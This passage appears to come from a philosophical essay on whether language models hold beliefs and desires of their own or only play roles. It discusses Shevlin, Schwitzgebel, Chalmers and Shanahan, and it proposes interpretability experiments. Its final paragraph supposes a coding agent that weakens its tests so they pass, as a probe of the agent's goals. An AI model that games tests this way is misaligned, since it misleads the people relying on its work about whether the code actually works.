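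Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, including Shevlin, defend a similar position in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). They think we should attribute beliefs and desires to a system that behaves as if it has them, unless we find a good reason not to. They are more cautious about consciousness, which they think demands more of a system. Some of their opponents object that models fail when small details of a task change. We would similarly doubt that a student understands arithmetic if she passes one teacher's tests but only guesses on everyone else's.

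Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system can have an ability and still fail for some other reason. For example, language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. This is a good excuse because we can test it. If it is right, the model should do better when someone puts spaces between the letters. Untestable excuses would protect the claim that a model has beliefs from any evidence against it.

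Schwitzgebel's account of belief also suggests that people will come to say robots believe things based on what the robots say and do, and on whether calling it belief helps to predict them. By this standard, Smolin and Wilder's experiment is the right kind of evidence. A model that estimates a risk differently when it screens patients than when it bets would be an in-between case, like Juliet. But Schwitzgebel's stereotype also includes conscious experiences, which a robot may not have. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has offered a modified notion, "belief*", to avoid the question of whether robots are conscious. If people relied on robots' beliefs* every day, they would probably soon just call them beliefs.

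That would be a fact about how people use a word, and companies can influence that use. Shevlin cites a survey of over 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point thought their chatbot was conscious or sentient. He also points out that developers design chatbots to seem human.

A belief also explains less if a system needs very little to have it. Chalmers says that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal and represents the temperature, in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind. But an engineer who knows how the thermostat's switch works learns nothing new from hearing that it "wants" the room to be at 70 degrees. Attributing goals and beliefs to a coding agent is more informative, because it helps us predict what the agent will do when its first plan fails.

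### Is the model playing a role?

Someone could agree that beliefs predict what a model will say and still deny that the beliefs are the model's own. An audience can predict the lines of an actor playing Hermia from Hermia's belief that Lysander is dead, although the actor knows he is alive. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed understanding chatbots as playing characters in this way. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object. If we rerun the end of the game from the same point, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The chatbot was playing someone with an object in mind, but it had not settled on a particular object.

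Shevlin objects that playing a role normally requires an underlying agent to play it. Such an agent would presumably have beliefs of its own. A defender of the role-play view could compare the model to a novel instead of an actor, since a novel can have characters with beliefs without believing anything itself. Shevlin also thinks users will find it hard to keep treating a chatbot as fiction when its makers designed it to seem sincere. That may be true, but it is a point about the psychology of users rather than that of the model.

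Experiments on a model's internal states could help decide between these views. Suppose researchers have found a state that seems to encode how likely a patient is to have kidney disease. They could copy it from a run about a sick patient into a run about a healthy one. If one belief guides the model's answers, the reported probability, screening decisions and bets should all change by about the amounts Smolin and Wilder's formula implies. If the report changes but the bets don't, "belief" is a label for several states, as "thirst" might be in rats. To avoid simply fitting the mapping to the data, the researchers should find the state using only the reports and then test it on the bets.

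Even if all the answers changed together, the belief might still belong to a character the model is playing. To test this, researchers could tell the model to play a doctor who thinks that everyone is healthy, but also let it send a private warning about any patient at serious risk. The diagnoses it gives in character should become more optimistic whether or not the belief is part of the role. If the state that encodes the risk keeps its value and still causes the model to send warnings, the model resembles an actor with a belief of its own. If the state changes with the character and the warnings stop, the belief is better understood as part of the role.

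Researchers need a different experiment to test for desires. Suppose a coding agent changes a program until it passes a set of tests. The agent may want the program to work, or it may only want the tests to pass. Researchers could also let it edit the tests. An agent that only wants the tests to pass could then make them easier, which an agent that wants a working program has no reason to do. If the agent makes the tests easier only when the prompt describes it as a careless programmer, its goal probably belongs to the character too.
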